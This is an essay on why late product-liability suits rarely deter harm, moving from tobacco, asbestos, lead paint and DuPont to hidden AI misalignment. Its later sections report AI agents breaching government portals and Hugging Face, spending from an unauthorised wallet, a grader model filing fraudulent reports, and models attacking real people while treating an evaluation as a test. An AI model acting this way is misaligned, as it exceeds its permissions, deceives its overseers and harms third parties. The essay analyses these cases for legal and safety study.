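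Courts can add interest to make up for delay, and punitive damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability. Neither would help in this example, because the company already owes more than its assets are worth.

The formula includes only the legal lag because latency reduces the present value of both the harm and the payment. If the disease takes 30 years to appear, $10 billion of harm discounted at 7% a year has a present value of $1.31 billion. The deterrent shrinks in the same proportion, to $68 million, so the company still faces about 5 cents per dollar of harm. Counted this way, a later harm justifies less spending on prevention, so latency alone does not make the deterrent too weak.

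This argument depends on society discounting future deaths at the same rate as a company discounts its money, and many people would reject that. If society uses 3%, the harm has a present value of $4.1 billion, while the company, still using 7%, sees a threat of $68 million, or less than 2 cents per dollar of harm. Long latency can also lower p and A, because witnesses die and companies close.

### The people who decide, and the case of DuPont

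Companies act through executives, who may leave long before the claims arrive. An executive who approved a product in 1950 and retired in 1960 had little personal reason to worry about a judgment in 1990. A falling share price could have given executives a reason to care, if investors had expected large claims and sold their shares. But the tobacco, asbestos and lead paint companies kept much of the evidence to themselves, so investors had less reason to sell.

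The chemical company DuPont may have made a similar choice without any such conflict between executives and owners. For six decades it emitted PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) ask why litigation, regulation and concern for reputation all failed to stop it. They also ask whether the pollution was profitable, a question prompted partly by the company's February 2017 settlement of litigation over the chemical for about $670 million.

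Shapira and Zingales used internal documents released in trials to reconstruct DuPont's decision as it looked at the time. In the 2017 version of the study, they conclude that polluting was rational for the company at reasonable estimates of the chance of detection, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. In explaining this, they put most weight on the long delay between deciding to emit and paying for it. Executives who faithfully served their shareholders could therefore have made the same decision. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because deterrence had failed there, so the case cannot show how often companies make this calculation, but it does show that doing harm can be financially rational for a company.

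### Moving the money instead of removing the danger

A company that expects claims decades from now can make its product safer or arrange to have less to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that the long gap between exposure and disease gives companies many ways to avoid paying. For example, a large manufacturer can leave its most hazardous work to a separate small company, which may have few assets or no longer exist when its workers fall ill thirty years later. In the formula, this lowers A and leaves H unchanged, or raises H if the small company is less careful.

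Ringleb and Wiggins link the expansion of liability in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. Small companies start up for many other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the link is real, companies noticed the new law, as deterrence requires, but some responded by changing who would owe the damages. Companies can also leave less money for injured people by paying out spare cash to shareholders or borrowing on terms that put lenders first. Johnson & Johnson similarly tried to leave its talc claims with a new subsidiary, but the courts blocked it.

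Victims of a slow disease may be better off if a large company injured them. Calhoun and Hiller (1988) argue, using the case of Johns-Manville, that a powerful corporation can postpone liability and sometimes escape it, but may also still be able to pay when the illnesses appear. Small contractors from the 1940s could not have funded a trust in 1988, as Johns-Manville did.

### Asbestos use before and after Borel

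American asbestos use rose from 20,400 tonnes in 1900 to 803,000 in 1973, according to Virta (2006), in *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003*. Matos and Virta (2005), in *Asbestos End-Use Statistics*, give the amount for each year from 1975. Setting some of these figures beside the main legal events produces this timeline:

| Year | US asbestos use (tonnes) | Event |
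| --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | 803,000 | Federal ban on most sprayed asbestos insulation (April); *Borel* decision (September) |
| 1975 | 551,000 | |
| 1976 | 659,000 | Stricter federal limit on dust at work takes effect |
| 1979 | 561,000 | |
| 1980 | 359,000 | |
| 1982 | 247,000 | Johns-Manville files for bankruptcy |
| 1986 | 120,000 | Federal limit on dust at work cut to a tenth of the 1976 level |
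| 1989 | 55,300 | Federal government bans most asbestos products |
| 1991 | 34,800 | Appeals court overturns most of the ban |
| 2000 | 14,600 | |
| 2003 | 4,650 | |

Since 2018 the country has used 500 tonnes or less a year (U.S. Geological Survey (2025) figures).

The turn in 1973 is hard to attribute to *Borel* because several other things happened at about the same time. Selikoff's findings were already well known, federal limits on workplace dust were new, and a recession began that November. Virta also thinks the American market had matured. Asbestos suits had cost Johns-Manville little by the end of 1977, so if liability influenced manufacturers in the first few years, it was through the prospect of large claims rather than the expense of paying them.

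Asbestos use fell most sharply in 1980, by 36%. Cement pipe, flooring and roofing accounted for about 70% of that drop. All three are building materials, and 1980 was a bad year for construction. Borel and other insulation workers had sued over a different product, thermal insulation, which accounted for only 15,000 of the 609,000 tonnes of asbestos used in 1977.

The availability of substitutes seems to have mattered too. Between 1978 and 1984, flooring manufacturers cut their annual use of asbestos from 138,000 tonnes to 46,000, while manufacturers of brakes, clutches and similar products went on using about 50,000 tonnes a year. A general fear of lawsuits cannot explain that difference. Brake manufacturers probably had more trouble finding another material that could withstand the heat.

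The evidence that liability reduced asbestos use is stronger after 1991, when the appeals court overturned most of the federal ban. Manufacturers could then legally go back to asbestos in many products, but they did not, and use fell by more than half over the next nine years. By 2003, sixteen countries had full or partial bans. The United States was not one of them, but its use had fallen by more than 99% from the peak.

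Something other than a ban must have kept American manufacturers away from asbestos, and the threat of lawsuits is an obvious candidate. Virta writes that liability contributed to their shift to substitutes such as fibreglass shingles and plastic pipe. But limits on workplace dust were also still tightening, and many customers no longer wanted asbestos at any price. Those customers learned of the danger partly through lawsuits, so the effects of liability and publicity are particularly hard to separate here.

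Much of Western Europe also gave up asbestos, with more bans and far fewer lawsuits, so liability was evidently not necessary to end its use. Soviet production, in Russia and Kazakhstan, kept growing until 1982. World consumption in 2003 was still about 2.1 million tonnes, or 45% of its 1980 level, and China was the largest user.

Liability also came too late to prevent most of the exposure. By about 1965, before any insulation worker had sued the manufacturers, the United States had already used roughly 61% of the asbestos it would use between 1900 and 2003. But use later fell so much that lawsuits would have mattered even if they caused only a small part of the decline. If use had stayed at its 1973 level, Americans would have used about 23 million tonnes from 1975 to 2003 instead of 5.2 million. If lawsuits caused a tenth of that reduction, they kept 1.8 million tonnes of asbestos out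 of buildings and vehicles.

### Cigarette prices after 1998

The largest cigarette companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack in the week they signed the Master Settlement Agreement. That was about a fifth of the retail price, which was then a little over $2. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette sales by 3% to 5%, which implies that sales would fall by roughly 6% to 10% after this increase.

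The tobacco companies' payments work like a tax on future sales, and the companies could pass the cost on to smokers through higher prices. Smokers therefore paid much of the industry's penalty for deceiving them. If the companies had instead owed a fixed sum for past sales, raising prices would not have reduced the debt. A legislature could have raised prices by the same amount with an ordinary tax, in any year, without proving wrongdoing.

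The long-term trend in adult smoking shows no clear effect of the settlement. Federal surveys found that about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% in 1995, before any cigarette company had paid damages to a smoker. By 2005 the figure was about 21%. Proportionally, smoking declined about as fast after 1995 as before. Health warnings, taxes and smoke-free workplaces had been reducing smoking for decades.

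Teenagers are a more promising case. Smoking among high school students rose during the early 1990s, reached about 36% in 1997, and fell to about 22% by 2003. Young people have less money and respond more to prices, and the settlement also removed billboards and paid for a campaign against youth smoking. But many states raised their own cigarette taxes in the same years, and Congress raised the federal one, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

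The companies did not become as honest as the settlement might suggest. Eight years after it, Judge Kessler still had to order them to stop using misleading terms such as "light".

### Lead paint, where regulation came first

Liability can explain little of the move away from lead paint. Manufacturers gradually replaced white lead with other pigments, especially titanium dioxide, and the federal government banned lead paint for homes 28 years before a jury first held pigment manufacturers responsible.

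A manufacturer in 1930 had little reason to fear a future verdict. Its lawyers would have told it that no child had ever won such a case and that nobody would be able to tell whose pigment was on the wall, so p in the formula was close to zero. Children's blood lead levels have fallen steeply since the 1970s, largely because of regulation, including the removal of lead from petrol. Lawsuits against paint manufacturers contributed almost nothing to the fall.

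### What late payments can still do

Compensation can be worthwhile even if it deters no one. A widow needs the money just as much if the company that killed her husband stopped selling asbestos twenty years earlier. This argument is strong for asbestos but much weaker for tobacco, because the states took the vast majority of the money and most smokers got nothing.

A late payment can also prevent future injuries if the hazard is still there. Lead paint on an old window frame can poison children who have not been born yet, so the clean-up money that California's governments won may protect them. But money cannot remove asbestos fibres that are already in someone's lungs.

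The archives remain after the cases that produced them have ended, and researchers still use documents like these, as in the DuPont study. A regulator who has read how one industry hid a danger may ask better questions of another industry. That helps with the problem Shavell identified, that companies usually know more about their risks than their regulators do.

The most ambitious claim for late liability is that it deters other industries, even when it comes too late to change the conduct of the company that pays. A manager in 1950 had no example of a manufacturer paying heavily for a disease that took years to develop. By 1990 Johns-Manville was a famous example, and a sensible manager should have raised his estimate of p. Lawyers and judges had also worked out much of the law by then, which should have shortened the expected lag.

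DuPont is a counterexample to the idea that late liability deters other companies. Its six decades of emissions began in the early 1950s and continued through *Borel*, the asbestos bankruptcies and the tobacco settlement, so it could have learned from all three. If Shapira and Zingales are right about its incentives, the liability it could expect was too small to change its decision.

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) raises a more general doubt about how much liability adds, since market forces and regulation also make products safer. This argument is strong for a widely sold product with an obvious defect, because customers will stop buying it. It is weaker for a product that causes cancer after thirty years, because customers cannot avoid a danger they do not know about. Lawsuits over such a product may improve safety partly by making the danger public.

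Something like this may have happened with baby powder. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the talc-based version in the United States though no regulator had banned it. The company said demand had fallen, partly because of misinformation and lawyers' advertisements.

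## How closely does hidden AI misalignment resemble these harms?

Like tobacco, asbestos and lead paint, hidden AI misalignment could injure many people before any of them knew what had happened, while the company that made the product held most of the evidence. The largest difference is that the developer may not know about the problem either. The cases that came to light in 2026 did so within days or months rather than decades, but developers now replace their models so quickly that even a fast lawsuit would usually concern a product no longer on sale.

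### Asbestos and forever chemicals

*What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (Mathias, 2019) reports that Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, compared AI to asbestos at a medical conference in Boston in June 2019. HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare* gives his explanation that machine learning turns up everywhere although nobody deliberately installed it, and that it has "possibly some latent bad effects that you might regret later", when it has become too hard to remove it all. He was thinking partly of software that reads medical images. The Berkman Klein Center (2020), which he directed, recounts his example of MIT students who changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, after which Google's software identified the cat as guacamole with complete certainty.

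*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI policy, similarly compares AI systems to PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes DuPont's PFOA. By its account, DuPont's toxicologists linked low doses to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence while the chemicals spread into food packaging and drinking water. The essay argues that some AI harms also build up in small doses. A hiring system that always ranks certain applicants slightly lower can do as much damage over time as one that rejects them outright, but it is harder to notice, and it would be nearly impossible to tell which applicants lost a job because of it.

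The essay concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators face a fairly limited set of chemicals, whereas developers keep releasing new models, and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Restricting a system that produces text also raises free-speech problems that restricting an industrial chemical does not.

Zittrain worried about software that makes mistakes nobody notices, and most of the PFAS essay's examples are ordinary flaws such as biased rankings. Neither comparison was mainly about systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Hidden misalignment adds a difficulty that no chemical presents, because an AI system may behave differently when something suggests that it is being tested.

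### Feature by feature

| Feature | Tobacco | Asbestos | Lead paint | Hidden AI misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latency | 20 to 50 years | About 40 years for mesothelioma | Short once a child swallows lead, but the paint is often decades old | Unknown; anything from days to never |
| Spread over victims | Tens of millions of smokers | Mostly workers in certain trades | Small children in older homes | Potentially everyone who uses a model, and people who never did |
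| Traceability | Brand known, cause of illness disputed | Disease points to asbestos, but many makers | Maker almost never known | Users know the developer, but the injury may look like an ordinary mistake |
| Who holds the evidence | Companies, alongside published studies | Mostly published research | Published reports and trade association records | Almost entirely the developer |
| Unexposed group | Non-smokers | People in other trades | Children in newer homes | Hard to find among people, but researchers can compare models |
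| Largest possible loss | Millions of deaths over decades | Enough claims to bankrupt dozens of companies | Brain damage in children, and clean-up costs in the billions | Possibly more than any company or government could pay |

Biology determines how long mesothelioma takes to appear after asbestos exposure. With AI, the delay is mostly the time it takes somebody to notice the harm, so it varies widely and people can shorten it by looking harder. For example, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company noticed within days.

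Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, but it could not tell whose they were. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI board member and an OpenAI co-founder have both called on the company to release more about what happened, and that the co-founder asked for a detailed transcript. A chatbot user is in a better position because she knows which company runs the chatbot, much as smokers knew their brands. Her problem is likely to be showing that the model's answer, and not her own error or bad luck, caused her injury.

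The lack of an unexposed group is a serious obstacle to measuring harm from AI. Doll and Hill managed with very few non-smokers, but they did have some, and other people's smoking didn't affect whether those men got a job or a correct diagnosis. A person who has never used a chatbot may still have a doctor, employer or bank that relies on one. The few people who avoid AI altogether probably differ from everyone else in age, work and income, which makes them a poor comparison group.

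Researchers can partly make up for this by experimenting on the model. Anyone with access can ask two models the same question thousands of times and compare the answers. This is good evidence of what a model tends to do, so it bears on general causation, but it cannot show what happened to the people who took the model's advice.

### When the developer knows and stays silent

The tobacco companies knew that smoking was dangerous and denied it for decades. Nothing on that scale has come to light in AI, but in 2026 OpenAI at times knew about misbehaviour it had not made public.

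The best-documented case began at about four in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency and turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

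| Date (2026) | Event | Days after the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | Agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |

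OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Four weeks is a long time to leave a government website open to the same attack, but the delay isn't evidence of a plan to hide the breach. OpenAI was working through a large backlog of old records, and it reported the breach itself.

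OpenAI has less of an excuse for not disclosing what it calls the wiki incident, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could rebuild deleted pages because the wiki kept its own edit history, but they would have had nothing to find if the agents had left no trace outside OpenAI's systems.

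OpenAI has since been much more open than the tobacco companies were. On 16 September it published six reports of AI misbehaviour and added that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Cigarette manufacturers told the public roughly the opposite about their own product in their 1954 advertisements.

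Such candour may help future plaintiffs. Lior argues in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* that a court should ask whether misalignment in general was foreseeable, since hardly anyone can predict its particular form. Otherwise, developers could always escape liability by pointing to details nobody expected. The Fifth Circuit took a similarly broad view of foreseeability in *Borel*.

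The same public warnings could also help the defence. A developer could argue, as tobacco companies did about smokers, that anyone who relies on a chatbot has accepted the risk. The argument is weaker for hidden misalignment, because users who know that chatbots make mistakes do not know that the one they are using tends to agree with people who are wrong. Clarence Borel, similarly, knew that asbestos dust was unpleasant but not that it could kill him.

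### Evidence that outsiders may not publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

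The assessment concerned the speed of research, not misalignment, but it is a good test of how much the public can check. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version, which METR read, also gave a central estimate of just under double, but added that a higher figure seemed "plausible" (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public version was consistent with the private one but left out that caveat. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

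This is still a large improvement on the tobacco industry, which hid even the existence of some of its research from opponents for decades. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence, so a plaintiff's lawyer would at least know what to ask for. Commercial secrecy also protects documents less than legal privilege does, because a judge can order a company to hand over trade secrets. But the judge would probably add a protective order to keep them confidential, and the next plaintiff might have to start again.

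### When the developer does not know

Suppose a model behaves well in every test its developer runs but badly in some situations the developer never thought to test. There would be no worried memos from executives or reports from scientists for anyone to smuggle out, as the paralegal Merrell Williams did with Brown & Williamson's papers.

Recent test results suggest this is a realistic possibility. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that "alignment is not solved" and finds that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that advanced models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

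Anthropic has published figures on how often recognising a test seems to change what a model does. The figures, based on readings of the model's internal state, give the share of audit conversations in which treating the situation as a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. That share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even of whether it got better or worse. The objection is sound. If in 43% of these conversations the model acted on the belief that it was being tested, good results in them are weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

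Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. During a security evaluation by the institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were only part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for this. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. A developer that saw only the model's reasoning might have dismissed the attack as harmless play-acting, so Järviniemi and colleagues want evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment despite that reasoning.

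Some failures will appear only after release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan (2026) accepts that laboratory tests cannot reveal everything and describes using AI models to find unknown misbehaviour from users' responses. This should work well when people complain, but probably less well when a model defers to users who are wrong, because the woman who misread her dose would have been pleased with the answer.

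A developer that honestly does not know its model is misaligned is in a much better legal position than a tobacco company was. It has hidden nothing, so punitive damages are unlikely, and a court that required actual knowledge, as California's did for lead paint, would have to find for the company. A negligence claim would depend on whether the company had tested its model carefully enough. Unlike the manufacturers in *Borel*, AI developers run many tests, and one whose model passed them all could fairly argue that it had taken reasonable care. Under strict liability its care would not matter, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the misalignment existed and had caused her injury.

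### Records that nobody has read

A developer may hold a complete record of what its model did but not have looked at it. The tobacco, asbestos and lead paint industries hardly faced this middle case between knowing and not knowing.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. They dated from January to 6 October, but most had happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose these until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the wallet to make an unauthorised payment. OpenAI discovered this in September, although the model's written reasoning had been in the company's records all along. In that reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

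That text is rather like the damaging memos in the tobacco archives, except that no employee wrote it and apparently none read it for more than two months. It is unclear whether a court would treat a company as knowing everything in its own logs, but under the standard in *Borel*, a plaintiff could at least argue that the company should have known. UK AISI reports that people monitor AI agents partly through this kind of written reasoning, so if it becomes less reliable, plaintiffs will lose evidence as well.

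Automated checks did not always help either. In another case Forlini describes, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model graded the responses and marked some correct and others incorrect, so it did not consistently flag the intrusion. In the case from 6 October, the misbehaving model was itself a grader and tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

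The 19 cases do not measure how common hidden misalignment is. OpenAI counts any action that a developer did not authorise and would not have wanted, whether or not it reflects a lasting disposition to pursue unintended aims. All 19 also came from a company that searched its records and chose to publish, and the list would not include a disposition that stayed hidden.

### What would make an AI case easier to prove

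Clarence Borel had to remember whose insulation he had handled. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and could date it to within about an hour. Asbestos manufacturers had no comparable record of who had breathed their fibres. Tracing harm this way depends on the developer keeping the records, and the records in this case came from OpenAI's internal training and testing. An ordinary customer's conversations may be harder to recover years later.

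Investigators can also get a model to repeat its behaviour, as they did with Mythos 5. Nobody could repeat Borel's exposure to asbestos to find out which company's dust had started his cancer. Rerunning a model helps with specific causation too, because an expert can enter the victim's question many times and count how often the model gives the harmful answer. If it does so in nine attempts out of ten, the developer will struggle to argue that the answer was a rare error.

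AI has few large developers, whereas asbestos plaintiffs eventually sued thousands of companies. Lior suggests that courts could use market-share liability when nobody can tell whose system did the harm, because the industry is so concentrated and the firms' models work in similar ways. The claim about similarity is doubtful. If a small adjustment can change how safe a model is, two companies' models are hardly interchangeable in the way that DES pills were. The rule may seldom be needed anyway, because most users know whose model they used.

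AI systems have also had small failures early, whereas asbestos exposure doesn't cause a mild mesothelioma within six months that could warn the manufacturer of worse harm. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches gave the whole industry notice while the damage was still limited, so it would be hard for any developer to say later that it could not have foreseen something similar. The breaches are a less useful warning about models that cause no visible trouble, and a developer that removes only the misbehaviour it can see may leave hidden misbehaviour in place.

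### Seven weeks between models

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions. GPT-6.1 Terra came out in between. Older models do not last long once newer ones arrive. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, which dates from November 2025, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software companies can still build on GPT-5.1, but OpenAI plans to shut it down for them too on 1 April 2027.

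| Interval | Length |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | 7 weeks |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.1's time in ChatGPT | 4 months |
| GPT-5.1's time on sale to software companies (planned) | Nearly 17 months |
| Mississippi's suit to its settlement with the tobacco companies | 3 years 2 months |
| Borel's suit to the appeal decision | 3 years 11 months |
| First smoker's suit to the first verdict that a company paid | 41 years |

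Mississippi's case was one of the quickest large successes in the three histories. If a state had sued over GPT-5.1 on the day it came out and moved just as fast, the settlement would have come 21 months after the model was withdrawn. At one new version every seven weeks, OpenAI would have released more than twenty newer versions by then. Seven weeks may be an unusually short gap, and a new version is not always a very different model, but no plausible correction for these would make the lawsuit as fast as the replacement of models.

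The rapid replacement of models also undermines the kind of research that won the asbestos cases. Selikoff could study men who had joined the insulation trade before 1943 because the product they handled stayed much the same for twenty years. A study that followed chatbot users for even five years would measure the combined effect of dozens of models, and probably couldn't identify which of them had done the harm.

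Rerunning the old model would be one way around this, but outsiders can lose that option quickly. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail (Anthropic's *Model deprecations*). Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were retired on 15 June 2026 (Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). After that, a plaintiff's expert needs the developer to have kept a copy and a judge to order access to it.

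Fast replacement helps people who have not yet been hurt. A developer can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers in a day, while old lead paint is still on the walls of many houses. Zittrain's fear that nobody could fully remove AI applies better to models that anyone can download, and to the code and decisions a faulty model leaves behind.

A new version does not necessarily remove the fault. If the training method produced the disposition, the next model may well have it too. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results across companies, which suggests that at least some of these problems are not peculiar to one model. If the disposition does carry over, a developer could still learn something useful about its current model from a judgment about an obsolete one, provided that somebody can show the two are alike.

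### A loss too large for any court

Asbestos diseases appeared over decades, which gave Johns-Manville time to set up a trust and pay claims partly from its later profits. Copies of an AI model share the same dispositions, so a situation that triggers harmful behavior in one copy could trigger it in many at once, and the damage might arrive in a single week.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, so its expected payment is $500 million, or 5 cents for each dollar of harm. That is about the same fraction as in the earlier example of a company with a 50% chance of paying after 20 years. But this calculation already assumes that the victims win immediately and with certainty, so better evidence and faster courts would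 not raise the figure.

Nobody has reliably estimated how likely such a loss is. The breaches of 2026 did little lasting damage, and both Anthropic and METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. But liability's incentive to prevent such a loss fails at any probability, because a developer that has already lost everything can pay no more for $100 trillion of damage than for $10 trillion. If the loss were bad enough to bring down governments, there would also be no court to hear the claim.

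## Are lawsuits over AI harms already moving faster?

Lawsuits over AI harms have started much sooner than those over tobacco, asbestos or lead paint did. Families have sued chatbot developers within months of a death, and one of those cases settled less than two years after the death. But nearly all the injuries were obvious at once, so the speed of these cases is weak evidence about harm that nobody notices.

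| Case | Harm alleged | Filed | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death of a 14-year-old, February 2024 | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Death of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | August 2025 | Pending |
| Tumbler Ridge families v. OpenAI | School shooting, February 2026 | April 2026 | Pending, with 30 more suits filed in September |
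| Florida v. OpenAI | Deception and public nuisance | June 2026 | Pending |
| Eight more states v. OpenAI | Mainly false claims of safety | October 2026 | Pending |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Risk of catastrophe | November 2026 | Pending |

### Deaths and shootings

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, died by suicide in February 2024 (ABA Journal, *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*) after using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the developer, Character Technologies, that October, alleging that a chatbot had prompted him to kill himself.

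In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. The judge left open whether a chatbot is a "product", according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*. Strict liability covers defective products, so a software company can try to avoid it by arguing that it provides a service.

The court never answered the question, so the next plaintiff still has to argue from the beginning that a chatbot is a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, 23 months after the death, and the judge dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the lawsuit (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The companies also agreed to settle several other families' suits at the same time (Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over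 teen suicides* (2026)).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI four months later, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI is contesting the suit.

In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Tobacco companies disputed specific causation in much the same way, by pointing to other possible causes of smokers' illnesses.

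A judge has since grouped *Raine* with similar California cases, over the family's objection. These cases numbered about two dozen by July 2026, when the plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). One wrongful death suit is going ahead separately in federal court, where a judge refused in April to pause it while the state cases continue (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026).

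Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eleven weeks later, seven families sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that the company failed to alert the authorities even after the shooter's account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". In September, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own suits (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

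In a suit over a different shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence would be harder to use over the Tumbler Ridge shooting if the families can prove their claims about the flagged account.

The AI suits were filed early, but none has yet produced a verdict against a developer. In the tobacco litigation, 41 years passed between the first suit and the first verdict that a company paid. Still, *Garcia* ended in a settlement, whereas the cigarette companies refused for decades to settle with anyone.

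### The social media model

State governments are following a plan that lawyers developed against social media companies. Thousands of families, school districts, Native American tribes and state attorneys general accused those companies of harming children. Federal courts gathered many of the suits in Oakland in 2022, and a state judge in Los Angeles took charge of others. Both courts planned bellwether trials, in which juries decide a few test cases so each side can estimate what the rest are worth. Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026* describes the OpenAI suits as similar litigation that is just beginning.

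The plan worked fairly quickly. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, puts the social media verdicts at $375 million by June 2026. In August, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reached a settlement with state attorneys general. The settlement came about four years after the Oakland cases were brought together, close to the three years and two months Mississippi took to settle with the tobacco companies.

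Social media companies could defend themselves with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that mostly protects websites from liability for what their users post. This defence may not help chatbot developers, because a chatbot's answers come from the developer's own product. Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. It also alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and weakened users' critical thinking. The state wants a court to stop these practices, end what it calls a public nuisance, and hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Altman still runs OpenAI, whereas tobacco and asbestos executives could expect to retire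 before any claim arrived.

The public nuisance claim avoids one of the two problems that defeated Rhode Island's lead paint case. Unlike the paint companies, OpenAI still controls its product, because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time. The other problem remains, because a court could find that harm from millions of private conversations, like harm from lead paint in private homes, does not interfere with a public right.

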